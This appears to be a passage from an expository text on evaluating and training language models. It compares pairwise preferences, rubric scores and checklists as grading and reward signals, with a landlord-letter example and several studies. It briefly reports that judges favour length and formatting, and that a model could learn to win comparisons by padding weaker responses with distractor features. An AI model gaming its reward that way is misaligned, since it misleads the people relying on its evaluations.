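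The pooled choices also can't show what kinds of grader produced them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices can't identify hidden types of grader, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more responses. For example, if each grader makes only one choice, two equal camps with opposite rankings produce the same 50–50 split on every pair as graders who all choose at random.

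### Two graders who disagree and are both right

Two graders can both follow the instruction to choose the better response and still choose different letters. Suppose one has spent a winter waiting for repairs. She asks herself which letter would get an engineer to the flat, and chooses A. The other needs to stay friendly with his landlord. He asks himself which letter he would be willing to send, and chooses B.

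Choosing B would have been a mistake under the four-level guide, which gives marks only for the request. An overall preference sets no such standard, so neither choice is a mistake. Each letter got one vote, so the Bradley-Terry model gives them equal scores, just as it would if nobody could tell them apart.

Graders can also disagree because they interpret the question differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. In that case, the developer should rewrite the question. If graders interpret the question the same way but want different things, the developer has learned something about users. Asking each grader the same question twice can't distinguish these cases, because someone who always reads "helpful"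 as "informative" will give consistent answers.

Asking graders the same question more than once can reveal that some have no stable opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues think people usually have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, but often form them on the spot when a question is unfamiliar or involves values. In their analysis of two datasets, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Some of these reversals may have occurred because the inconsistent annotators also held different views from the rest.

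### Recovering criteria from choices

Researchers have developed ways to infer which properties of responses predict people's choices. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) give a language model pairs of responses, along with the human choice for each pair, and ask it for rules that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Their software groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. It then has a model apply each remaining rule to the data, and keeps those that best reproduce the human choices.

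One test of whether the rules carried real information used a dataset with the human choices reversed, so that the response people had rejected counted as the better one. When GPT-4o was asked only for the best response, it agreed with 27% of the reversed choices. When it was given rules recovered from 65 reversed pairs, its agreement on new pairs rose to 66%.

Movva and colleagues use a statistical method that does not require anyone to propose rules. They convert each response in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtract one list from the other. A neural network called a *sparse autoencoder* describes the difference with 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A language model writes a description of each feature from examples, and a regression estimates how the feature changes a response's chance of being chosen, holding length constant.

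Across seven datasets, these features achieved an average of 67% of a conventional reward model's improvement over chance. Some annotators explained their choices in writing, and 60.4% of their explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% that matched at least one of four randomly chosen inactive features.

Both methods find correlations, so a rule can predict graders' choices even if no grader followed it. Findeis and colleagues warn that different sets of rules may explain the same data equally well.

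### Length and formatting

People tend to choose longer responses, though the size of the effect varies. Findeis and colleagues tested the rule "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" on three datasets, where guessing would match 50% of human choices. The rule matched 52% in AlpacaEval, 57% in Chatbot Arena (a site where the public votes on chatbots' replies) and 58% in PRISM (a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics). *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that chosen responses were only slightly longer, and that length, sentiment and politeness each had limited influence.

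PRISM contains overall ratings as well as ratings of separate attributes, so researchers can compare the two. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 of its responses, which 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100. They compared replies to the same prompt and held the other measured features constant. These were the changes in rating for an increase of one standard deviation in each feature:

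| Feature of the response | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.6 points |
| Similarity to the prompt | +3.7 |
| Lists and headings | +1.9 |
| Coherence | +1.6 |
| Cautions and caveats | +0.1 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | −2.1 |

Length had the largest effect, but ratings within a conversation typically spanned 52 points, so length alone decided few comparisons. The median reply was only 57 words long, and some of the extra words in longer replies were probably useful.

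Formatting seems to affect preferences even when length doesn't vary. Movva and colleagues found that Markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text, raised a response's predicted win rate by 19 percentage points on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). In Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries, using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the predicted win rate by 48 points. A letter to a landlord should be in paragraphs, so a preference learned from general chatbot replies could make letters worse.

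A public ranking can adjust for length by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = (r_A − r_B) + g × (difference in length)

Here g is the estimated effect of length on the voters. Suppose one chatbot beats another in 60% of votes, which is a log-odds of 0.41, and its longer answers account for 0.30 of that 0.41. The remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win rate of 53%. As with the essays in the TOEFL study, the adjustment also removes credit for anything useful in the extra text.

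Such a ranking measures more than style. The strongest effect that Movva and colleagues found on LMArena was a 31-point penalty for refusing a request. In many of these pairs, voters chose a response that complied with a harmful request over one that correctly refused it. The researchers reversed such votes and recalculated the site's Elo scores. Sixteen of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112. A model with a 50-point lead has a 57% chance of winning a comparison.

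### Tone, agreement and accuracy

The effect of tone depends on who is choosing and what they asked. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users liked jokes and informality, but annotators in PRISM and Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset disliked them. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found no apparent preference for politeness in arena votes but did find one in two other datasets. Response B's courtesy might therefore win it more votes in one dataset than in another.

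The prompts can also make a weight misleading. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. Hostility to environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, because 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these preferences could learn to penalise sustainability even where it is relevant.

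Agreement with the user has a similar complication, because a user may be right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had an LLM judge score how far each response validated the user's claims, and whether the claims themselves were valid. The table shows how much more often the chosen response was the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable:

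| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the most common result was that both responses agreed with the user equally. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. HH-RLHF and Community Alignment fit that conclusion on these two kinds of claim, but Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. The two responses they compared usually came from different models, so the more agreeable one may also have been better in other ways.

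The weight graders give to accuracy is harder to infer because they may not know which response is accurate. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) raised this problem. Findeis and colleagues cite it as finding that annotators sometimes favoured assertiveness over truthfulness, and Chen, Zheng and Zhu cite it as finding that people judged assertive responses to be more factual than they were. In PRISM, people also perceived longer replies as more factual. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, so their results don't measure how much graders value correct answers to them.

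Graders say they value accuracy. Before PRISM participants rated any replies, they gave factuality an average importance of 89 out of 100, just below helpfulness at 90. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested whether these stated priorities predicted the ratings. On average, people who considered an attribute more important did not give significantly more weight to the text feature meant to measure it. They did, however, favour models that other participants had perceived as strong on that attribute.

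The difference may be due to the crude text features. The factuality measure counted numbers and capitalised words, and it barely matched which replies people perceived as factual. So participants may have preferred replies that seemed to have the qualities they said they valued, and longer replies may have seemed to have more of those qualities.

### Qualities that nobody listed

*On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture in the RLHF Book, describes preferences as "what we reach for when there is no right answer", for example when someone asks which of two poems is better. A list of criteria for poems would probably miss much of what makes a poem worth reading. Even a letter to a landlord can fail in ways that nobody foresaw, as Response E did by telling the landlord not to go to any trouble. A grader asked to choose between Responses A and E would probably pick A at once, without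 needing a rule against feeble requests.

The attempts to recover criteria also leave much of the preference signal unexplained. The features that Movva and colleagues found accounted for only about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance. In PRISM, the twelve text features, the model's identity and the reply's position on the screen together explained only about 26% of the variation in ratings within a conversation. Some of the unexplained variation is inconsistency, but some may reflect qualities that nobody has thought to measure.

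A developer can therefore use preferences to find missing criteria, as with the letting agent's verdicts on the 100 letters. Graders' explanations help too, though people don't always know why they made a choice.

Disagreement can be useful in the same way. In Community Alignment, most annotators preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. They predicted each annotator's other choices slightly better when they learned that person's weight for this feature from up to 16 of their conversations. Using a single formatting score for everyone would have given those 18% the format they liked less. In PRISM, people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, so some users can also tell a chatbot what they want.

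The developer should first make sure that both graders know what the landlord letter is for. If they know that this landlord delays and that the tenant needs a commitment this week, but still split between A and B, they may disagree about how much goodwill a tenant should risk for a quick repair. A tenant who hopes to renew her lease could reasonably choose differently from one who is moving out in March. If each grader explains their choice in a sentence, the developer will have a record of that difference and can also spot a grader who simply chose the more elegant prose.

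## Rubric scores and overall preferences compared on the same work

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers judge responses to the same legal tasks both by filling in a rubric and by picking the better response. The lawyers' preferences matched the intended order of quality much better than their rubric scores did, and took less than half the time. But much of that advantage may come from the length of the answers, and the two methods differed in more than one way.

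### Thirty legal tasks

The tasks came from BigLaw Bench, a private collection owned by Harvey, a company that sells AI software to lawyers. One task is to rewrite a contract clause in the client's favour, and another is to draft questions for potential jurors. Legal experts wrote a separate rubric for each task, which awards points for particular elements and subtracts them for faults such as invented or irrelevant material.

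The researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write 50 answers to each task at each of three quality levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". Each level applied to six dimensions at once: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and handling of ambiguity. The levels gave the researchers an intended ranking that didn't depend on either grading method.

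The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or chose the better answer in each of the three pairs, with no ties allowed. The lawyers switched methods from one task to the next. They produced 1,539 rubric scores, at a median of 4.73 minutes each, and 1,530 preferences, at a median of 1.92 minutes each.

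Yang and colleagues measured success in two ways. The *win rate* is the share of pairs in which the higher-level answer was preferred or scored higher, with a tied rubric score counting as half. The rank correlation compares the intended order of the three levels with the order obtained by pooling all the judgements on a task. It is 1 if the orders match, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, and −1 if the order is reversed. For the lawyers, it averaged 0.908 with preferences and 0.150 with rubric scores. For GPT-5.4, it averaged 0.421 with preferences and −0.250 with rubric scores.

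| Grader | Win rate, overall preference | Win rate, rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

Guessing would give 50%, so most of the models' rubric scores slightly favoured the answers that were meant to be worse.

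### How pooling widens the gap

The lawyers' rank correlations are much further apart than their win rates, although both describe the same judgements. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer's preference is right 66.9% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of 17 is right 93% of the time. If each lawyer's rubric scores are right 54.2% of the time, the majority is right only 64% of the time. The actual results were similar. Pooled preferences put two levels in the right order on 83% to 97% of tasks, depending on the levels, and average rubric scores did so on 53% to 60%. With only 30 tasks, the rubric results can't be distinguished from guessing.

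The 0.908 therefore describes a panel of about 17 lawyers. A single lawyer's preference still went against the intended order a third of the time. A larger panel wouldn't necessarily improve the rubric scores. Yang and colleagues point out that adding lawyers brings the average score closer to whatever the rubric rewards, which may not be the intended order.

### Longer answers

The higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons, and an excellent answer was typically twice as long as an intermediate one. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the intended order more often than the lawyers or any model in the table did. Claude Opus 4.8's 89% may reflect good legal judgement, a preference for longer answers, or both.

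To examine this, the researchers asked 12 of the lawyers to return to pairs they had already judged. The excellent answer stayed the same, but Claude had rewritten the weaker one, which had been shorter than the excellent answer, to be longer by about the same amount. Across 300 such comparisons, the excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

A simple model splits the original advantage into a part that follows length (L) and a remainder (Q):

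win rate before = 50% + Q + L

win rate after = 50% + Q − L

Solving these gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points, so about two-thirds of the advantage over guessing was associated with length. If the answers had been equally long, the excellent one would have won about 57% of the time. The estimate is rough, and the 95% interval for the share not associated with length is 6% to 57%. As with the TOEFL essays, the effect of length isn't purely a bias, because a longer answer may cover more of the law.

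That 57% is close to the rubrics' 54.2%, but the two figures don't show which method would win if length were equal. The 57% covers only pairs that include an excellent answer, and the follow-up collected only preferences, so it doesn't show how the rubric scores would have changed.

The researchers also used surface features (word count, sentence length, readability, headings and lists) to predict which answer each grader would prefer. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, the predictions scored 0.67 for the lawyers, 0.57 for GPT-5.4 and 0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.4-mini's ranking of the three levels was also closer to the lawyers' than GPT-5.4's was, perhaps partly because it responded to the same features.

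### What the rubrics measured

The rubrics may have done badly because they only partly measured the six general qualities that the prompt varied. Each rubric listed points specific to its task. Yang and colleagues checked 84 items from five of the rubrics and found that 67 corresponded to one of the six qualities, usually completeness. But a rubric that mostly checks whether points are present will hardly register better handling of ambiguity.

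When the researchers compared an excellent answer with a good one on a single rubric item that awarded points, the two earned the same number of points 75.7% of the time. The excellent answer earned more 13.3% of the time and fewer 11.1% of the time.

A further problem with GPT-5.4's rubric scores was that it deducted more points from better answers. It awarded 9.4 points to intermediate answers, 9.9 to good ones and 10.3 to excellent ones, but deducted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0, leaving net scores of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. The rubrics subtract points for each instance of a fault, so longer answers can lose more points. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4's average score was higher for excellent answers than for intermediate ones on 83% of tasks, instead of 37%. For the lawyers, removing the deductions raised this share only from 57% to 63%.

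The intended order of the answers is an uncertain standard. In a check before the main study, GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent answer to the good one in only 69 of 100 pairs, and the good one to the intermediate one in 67. The researchers wanted a difficult test, and rejected other ways of creating the levels that produced up to 90% agreement. Some "good" answers were presumably better than the "excellent" ones they were paired with, so even a perfect grader would not have matched the intended order every time. The check also used overall comparison, so the researchers confirmed in advance that this method could detect the difference, but did not do the same for rubric scoring.

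The most senior lawyers matched the intended order least. Those with at least 20 years' experience had a win rate of 55.7% with preferences and 50.6% with rubrics, while those with four to seven years had 74.3% and 55.5%. The senior lawyers may have been less impressed by length or found the answers very similar. There were only seven in this group, so neither explanation has much support.

Yang and colleagues list further limits. All six dimensions rose and fell together in the answers they compared, but a real memo may be thorough and unclear, and a rubric might handle such trade-offs better than an overall choice. When GPT-5.4 graded answers that were strong on some dimensions and weak on others, overall preferences still did better than rubric scores, at 58% to 45%, but no lawyers judged these answers. The tasks cover only commercial practice in the United States, and another set of rubrics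 might have done better.

Two companies involved in the study also have a commercial interest in how people evaluate AI. Harvey supplied the tasks and rubrics, Snorkel AI recruited and paid 40 of the 51 lawyers, and each has an employee among the authors. However, the result is not favourable to Harvey's rubrics, and the researchers have released the judgements for others to reanalyse.

### Two differences at once

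A cleaner version of the same study would still not explain why preferences did better. The lawyers with a rubric judged one answer at a time and went through it item by item. The lawyers giving preferences saw two answers and judged each as a whole. Either difference could have produced the gap. In the table below, the first and last columns are the lawyers' rounded win rates, and the two in the middle are made up:

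| What matters | Rubric, one answer at a time | Overall score, one answer at a time | Rubric, two answers compared | Overall preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing | 54% | 54% | 67% | 67% |
| Judging the whole | 54% | 67% | 54% | 67% |

A developer could keep the rubric and have graders apply it to pairs of answers if comparing is what matters, or drop the rubric and ask for one overall score per answer if judging the whole is what matters. The study's results fit both possibilities equally well.

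Harshness can't explain the differences between the three averages, because each lawyer who scored a task scored one answer from each level. A harsh lawyer therefore lowered all three averages equally.

The study also had no condition with a single criterion. Its rubric scores were totals over many items, so their poor showing is not evidence against the four-level landlord guide. Testing that guide against an overall preference requires four kinds of question:

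| | One letter at a time | Two letters compared |
|---|---|---|
| One criterion | How strongly does this letter press the landlord to commit to a repair this week? | Which letter presses him more strongly to commit to a repair this week? |
| Overall quality | How good is this letter? | Which letter is better? |

Changing only the column shows the effect of comparing, and changing only the row shows the effect of using a single criterion. Researchers studying model outputs seem to ask the top right question least often.

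### Comparative judgement in education

Education researchers have long experience with overall preferences. In *comparative judgement*, assessors repeatedly choose the better of two pieces of work, and a statistical model, usually Bradley-Terry, turns the choices into a scale. The idea goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who argued in 1927 that people compare two things more reliably than they assign a value to either one alone. *A Collaboratively-Derived Research Agenda for E-assessment in Undergraduate Mathematics* follows Alastair Pollitt's 2012 account in describing the method as a holistic judgement made without a rubric. Supporters of the method recommend it for qualities that are hard to define, such as conceptual understanding.

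Supporters also cite its high reliability, but researchers disagree about how to measure that. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalysed 101 sets of comparisons using two measures. The more common one is *scale separation reliability*:

reliability = (variance of the scores − average squared standard error) / variance of the scores

If the scores have a variance of 4 and the average squared standard error is 0.6, reliability is 0.85. The other measure, *split-halves reliability*, divides the assessors into two random groups, builds a scale from each group's choices, and correlates the two scales. Across the 101 sets, median reliability was 0.91 on the first measure and 0.79 on the second. On the first measure, 95% of the sets passed the customary threshold of 0.70, but only 67% did on the second.

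Part of the gap is because each half has only half the data. Correcting for this with the Spearman-Brown formula raises a median of 0.79 to 0.88, but the correction is approximate because the formula was designed for tests made up of separate items.

The dispute is sharper over *adaptive* comparative judgement, which Pollitt promoted. Software uses the results so far to choose the next pair, typically matching pieces that seem close in quality so that assessors don't waste time on obvious choices. Tom Bramley and Sylvia Vitello showed that this inflates scale separation reliability. A likely reason is that an essay that wins its first comparisons by luck is then compared mostly with other winners, so its score has few chances to drop, and scores spread out more than the real differences in quality. Among sets with similar numbers of comparisons per piece, Kinnear and colleagues found a mean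 reliability of 0.92 with adaptive pairing and 0.85 without it. They recommend aiming for at least 0.80 on this measure instead of 0.70.

These figures describe a whole panel's results, so comparing them with one grader's reliability would be unfair. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging the grades of four of the Dutch undergraduates who used a checklist on the candy letters would raise reliability from 0.64 for one grader to 0.88.

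Comparisons also become time-consuming as the number of responses grows. The lawyers had three answers per task, which make three pairs, so both methods needed three judgements. A hundred answers make 4,950 pairs. Not every pair needs to be compared, but San Verhavert and colleagues estimated in 2019 that each piece must appear in 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70, and in 26 to 37 for 0.90. Kinnear and colleagues consider ten times as many comparisons as pieces generally sufficient, which means a thousand comparisons for a hundred answers. At the lawyers' speeds, those would take 32 hours, enough time for the same lawyers to score every answer four times with the rubric.

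More comparisons can't make people agree when they want different things. In three of the sets, members of the public compared cold-brew coffees, ice creams or pizzas. Each product appeared in more than a hundred comparisons, but reliability stayed below 0.80, probably because tastes differ.

### Irrelevant features in a comparison

Comparing responses makes small differences easier to see, including irrelevant ones. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested LLM judges on responses with *distractor features*, attributes that judges favor but that don't improve the response. Adding them reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of the rankings based on absolute scores. The researchers warn that a model could learn to win comparisons by adding such features to weaker responses.

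The smaller figure may partly reflect the coarseness of scores. For example, a judge might rate one letter 3.3 and another 3.1 before rounding, and add 0.3 for a flattering opening. Adding that opening to the second letter would reverse the judge's preference, but if the judge reports whole numbers, both letters score 3 before and after the change. Rounding hides the effect of the flattery, but it also hides the original difference between the letters. An absolute score can therefore be less affected by irrelevant features simply because it is less sensitive to all differences.

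A single criterion might protect a comparison from the influence of unrelated features better than a coarse scale would. If a judge has to decide which letter contains the stronger demand for a repair this week, a flattering opening is irrelevant, so the judge has a reason to ignore it. The earlier experiments on the halo effect suggest that the opening would still have some influence.

### The range of the scale

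Scores depend on the range of the scale, a choice that comparisons don't require. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six LLM judges rate 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The intraclass correlation between the students' average and the judges' average was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on the 0–10 scale and 0.840 on the 0–100 scale. Raters could give fractional scores on every scale, such as 3.7 out of 5, so the differences come from the range itself and not from the number of marks available.

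The scale with the highest agreement varied with the task. It was 0–100 for judging how similar two sentences are in meaning, at 0.928, and 0–10 for open-ended chatbot answers from a benchmark called MT-Bench, at 0.570. On MT-Bench, agreement was 0.517 on 0–5 and 0.470 on 0–100. But each benchmark supplied only 25 items, so the MT-Bench figures have a standard error of roughly 0.15 and their order could be due to chance. The overall advantage of 0–5 over 0–10 is also only about twice the standard error of either figure, though the comparison is somewhat firmer than that suggests because every scale was used on the same items.

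There is stronger evidence that the judges themselves are inconsistent across scales. After Li and colleagues converted each judge's scores to a common range, the average intraclass correlation across the three scales was 0.96 for moral choices but only 0.74 for MT-Bench answers. On open-ended work, changing the scale therefore changed some of the judge's assessments as well as the units. The judges were models from 2025 or earlier, run without extended reasoning, and newer models may be more consistent. Still, researchers who scored firmness from 1 to 4 and overall quality from 0 to 100 could mistake an effect of the scale for an effect of the criterion.

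### Running the missing comparison

Some studies outside AI already ask people to compare things on one property. In one study that Kinnear and colleagues collected, PhD students working for Ofqual, England's exam regulator, each made a thousand comparisons of the difficulty of mathematics questions. To fill the top row of the grid, the same students would also have to rate the difficulty of each question individually.

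Research on LLM judges has combined criteria with comparison in other ways. The judge in *PReMISE* (2026) receives a list of criteria and two responses, weighs the criteria it treats as relevant, and picks the better response overall, so the criteria serve as reminders for an overall preference. *Open Rubric System* (2026) also uses rubrics to compare pairs, and judges each pair in both orders to cancel any bias toward the first or second position. It compares this judge with a reward model that scores one response at a time, so the two differ in their use of written criteria as well as in whether they compare responses. Yang and colleagues propose giving lawyers a rubric to guide their comparisons, which would at least separate some of the differences in their own study.

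A developer could run all four conditions on the landlord letters. Separate groups of graders would each answer one of the four questions about the same pairs of letters. Both scoring groups would use a scale of 1 to 4. The developer would turn the scores into choices by picking the higher-scored letter and counting a tie as half, as the legal study did.

The developer should choose the standard of success as carefully as the questions. If the developer edits the letters to vary only their firmness and counts how often the firmer one wins, the test favors the criterion questions, much as the legal study may have favored overall preferences. It would be fairer to ask an experienced letting agent which letter in each pair is more likely to get a commitment, or to use landlords' actual replies. The firmer letter should be ruder in some pairs and shorter in others.

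With 400 judgements in each condition and win rates near 60%, the standard error of the difference between two conditions is about 0.035. Testing whether comparing helps more with one criterion than with overall quality requires subtracting one difference from another, which raises the standard error to about 0.05. Repeated judgements by the same graders or of the same letters would raise it further.

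Even if comparing letters on one criterion worked better, it would only show which letter is firmer, and both might ask for the repair "whenever is convenient". The developer could add a sample letter that is just firm enough to pass and have graders compare every other letter with it. A letter that usually loses to the sample isn't firm enough, even if it beats many other letters.

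## Criterion scores and preferences as training signals

A developer can use grades to train a model as well as to rank its letters. In training, the grade serves as a *reward*, a number that the training program tries to increase by adjusting the model. A grade used only for ranking has to be accurate just for existing letters, but a reward also affects which letters the model writes next.

### From a grade to a reward

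With overall preferences, the developer first trains a reward model, which gives each response a score r. For each pair in the data, training adjusts the reward model to reduce

loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected))))

The expression inside the outer brackets is the Bradley-Terry probability of the grader's choice. If the reward model scores B one point above A, the loss is 0.31 when the grader chose B and 1.31 when the grader chose A. After training on enough pairs, the reward model can score letters that nobody has read.

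An LLM judge can grade each written criterion separately, and the program then adds up the weighted grades. Alternatively, the judge can read the whole rubric and return one overall score.

Most of the experiments below then use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The program samples several responses to the same prompt and calculates for each

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

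It makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose the model writes four letters, and the judge scores them on the three weighted criteria used earlier. Response F names the fault, asks for a repair on Thursday and thanks the landlord. Response G thanks him warmly but never mentions the heating.

| Response | Names the fault (2) | Asks for a day this week (3) | Courteous (2) | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if only the day counts |
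|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | 5/7 = 0.71 | +0.28 | +1 |
| B | yes | no | yes | 4/7 = 0.57 | −0.28 | −1 |
| F | yes | yes | yes | 7/7 = 1.00 | +1.39 | +1 |
| G | no | no | yes | 2/7 = 0.29 | −1.39 | −1 |

The sum pushes the model strongly towards F and away from G, but only slightly towards A and away from B. The single criterion separates A from B sharply but doesn't favour F over A. A judge that gives one overall score with the rubric in view might give A 6 out of 10, B 7, F 9 and G 4. The advantages of A and B would then swap, and training would favour B, the letter without a date, over A.

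A judge that scores every letter two points too low produces the same advantages as an accurate one, because the offset cancels. The harshness that lowered agreement on the learners' essays would therefore do little damage here, but ranking two letters in the wrong order would do more.

### Adding up verdicts or scoring with the rubric in view

In mathematics and programming, developers already train models on a single criterion, whether the answer passes a program's check. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a rubric with one item and extends the method to questions that need several. The survey by Chen and colleagues includes earlier work in this direction: the general principles of Constitutional AI in 2022, rewards for each step of a solution in 2023, and rule-based rewards in 2024.

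Gunjal and colleagues collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions with reference answers. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o used each reference answer to write a rubric for its question, with 7.5 criteria on average. For a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient, one essential criterion was that the response recommend about 150 units over the first four hours. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

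They tested the trained models on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. These scores come from an earlier version of the paper. Where there are two figures, the first is for rubrics written by o3-mini and the second is for rubrics written by GPT-4o.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, no rubric | 24.9% | 34.1% |
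| Overall score, reference answer in view | 31.6% | 37.8% |
| General criteria, added up | 24.7% | 34.9% |
| Question-specific criteria, added up | 25.6%, 29.8% | 33.3%, 30.3% |
| Overall score, question-specific criteria in view | 31.1%, 31.9% | 38.6%, 36.6% |

Training on one overall score from a grader that saw the rubric worked better than training on the total of separate verdicts, whichever model wrote the rubrics. HealthBench itself adds up verdicts on separate criteria, so the overall score's similarity to the test doesn't explain its advantage. The science results are less certain, because scores varied by several points between repeated runs of the same test.

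Gunjal and colleagues think the judge balanced the criteria for each question better than their fixed weights did. But the verdict on each criterion was only yes or no, while the overall score had ten levels, which allowed credit for partly meeting a criterion. Adding up graded verdicts would show how much the yes-or-no format hurt the results.

The 2026 version of *Rubrics as Rewards* reports relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond compared with an overall score without a rubric. In the earlier table, the HealthBench rise from 24.9% to 31.9% is 7 percentage points, or a relative gain of 28%.

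Much of the benefit of rubric rewards may come from the reference answers. An overall score from a judge that saw the reference answer did almost as well as the best rubric reward on HealthBench, and general criteria did no better than no rubric. In a separate test, rubrics that o3-mini wrote with reference answers led to a score of 35.9%, compared with 32.4% for rubrics it wrote without them. The rubric seems to have helped mainly by giving a fairly weak judge a description of what a good answer to each question contains.

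Gunjal and colleagues also tried keeping only the essential criteria, which lowered the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 34.9%. Questions in their medical data have between two and three essential criteria on average, so this is some evidence against very short rubrics for medical advice, but weaker evidence about a letter with one decisive purpose. Removing the labels that told the judge how important each criterion was did not lower the score, which was 38.8%.

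### Checklists against reward models

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, directly compared criteria with preference-trained reward models. They took 130,000 instructions from real chatbot conversations and had small models write responses of varying quality. For each instruction, a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then read the responses and wrote a checklist of ways a response could fail, giving each item a weight from 0 to 100.

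The same large model graded two new responses on each item from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 such scores to reduce noise. Where a program could check an item, such as whether a text contains a certain word, they averaged in its result too. They turned these scores into preferences by taking each response's weighted average over the checklist and labelling the higher-scoring response "chosen". They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the pairs by *direct preference optimisation*, which adjusts a model to favour the chosen responses without a separate reward model.

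For comparison, two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, picked the chosen responses instead, as did the large model when it gave an overall score without a checklist.

| Source of the choices | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
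| Large model, no checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Large model, checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The first three tests measure how well responses meet stated requirements, and the last two measure how often a judge prefers them to GPT-4's. The IFEval figures use the strictest scoring, and the AlpacaEval figures adjust for length. The checklist was the only source that didn't lower any of these scores, but Skywork did better on both preference tests. The paper's title therefore claims too much, since a good reward model was better than checklists at teaching the model to win comparisons, though worse at teaching it to follow detailed instructions.

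The last two rows are the best comparison for judging what criteria add, because the same large model did the grading in both. Its choices produced a better model on every test when it used the checklist. One example suggests why. When asked to translate a greeting into Spanish, the small model produced one correct translation and one string of fragments in several languages. The large model gave both 100 points without a checklist, but 95 and 0 with one. However, Viswanathan and colleagues didn't try an overall score with the checklist in view, the method that did best for Gunjal's group.

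Checklists written after reading responses also worked better than those written from the instruction alone, with FollowBench scores of 75.3 versus 72.8. Lloyd-Jones had test writers read trial responses before setting the levels for much the same reason.

### Why a good grader can be a bad reward

On RewardBench, a test of whether a grader picks the response that people consider better, the checklist scores were less accurate than Skywork's in every category where figures were reported for both. Yet training on them improved the model's instruction following more than training on Skywork's scores did. Accuracy on existing responses is a poor guide to how well a reward will work in training, because training changes the responses.

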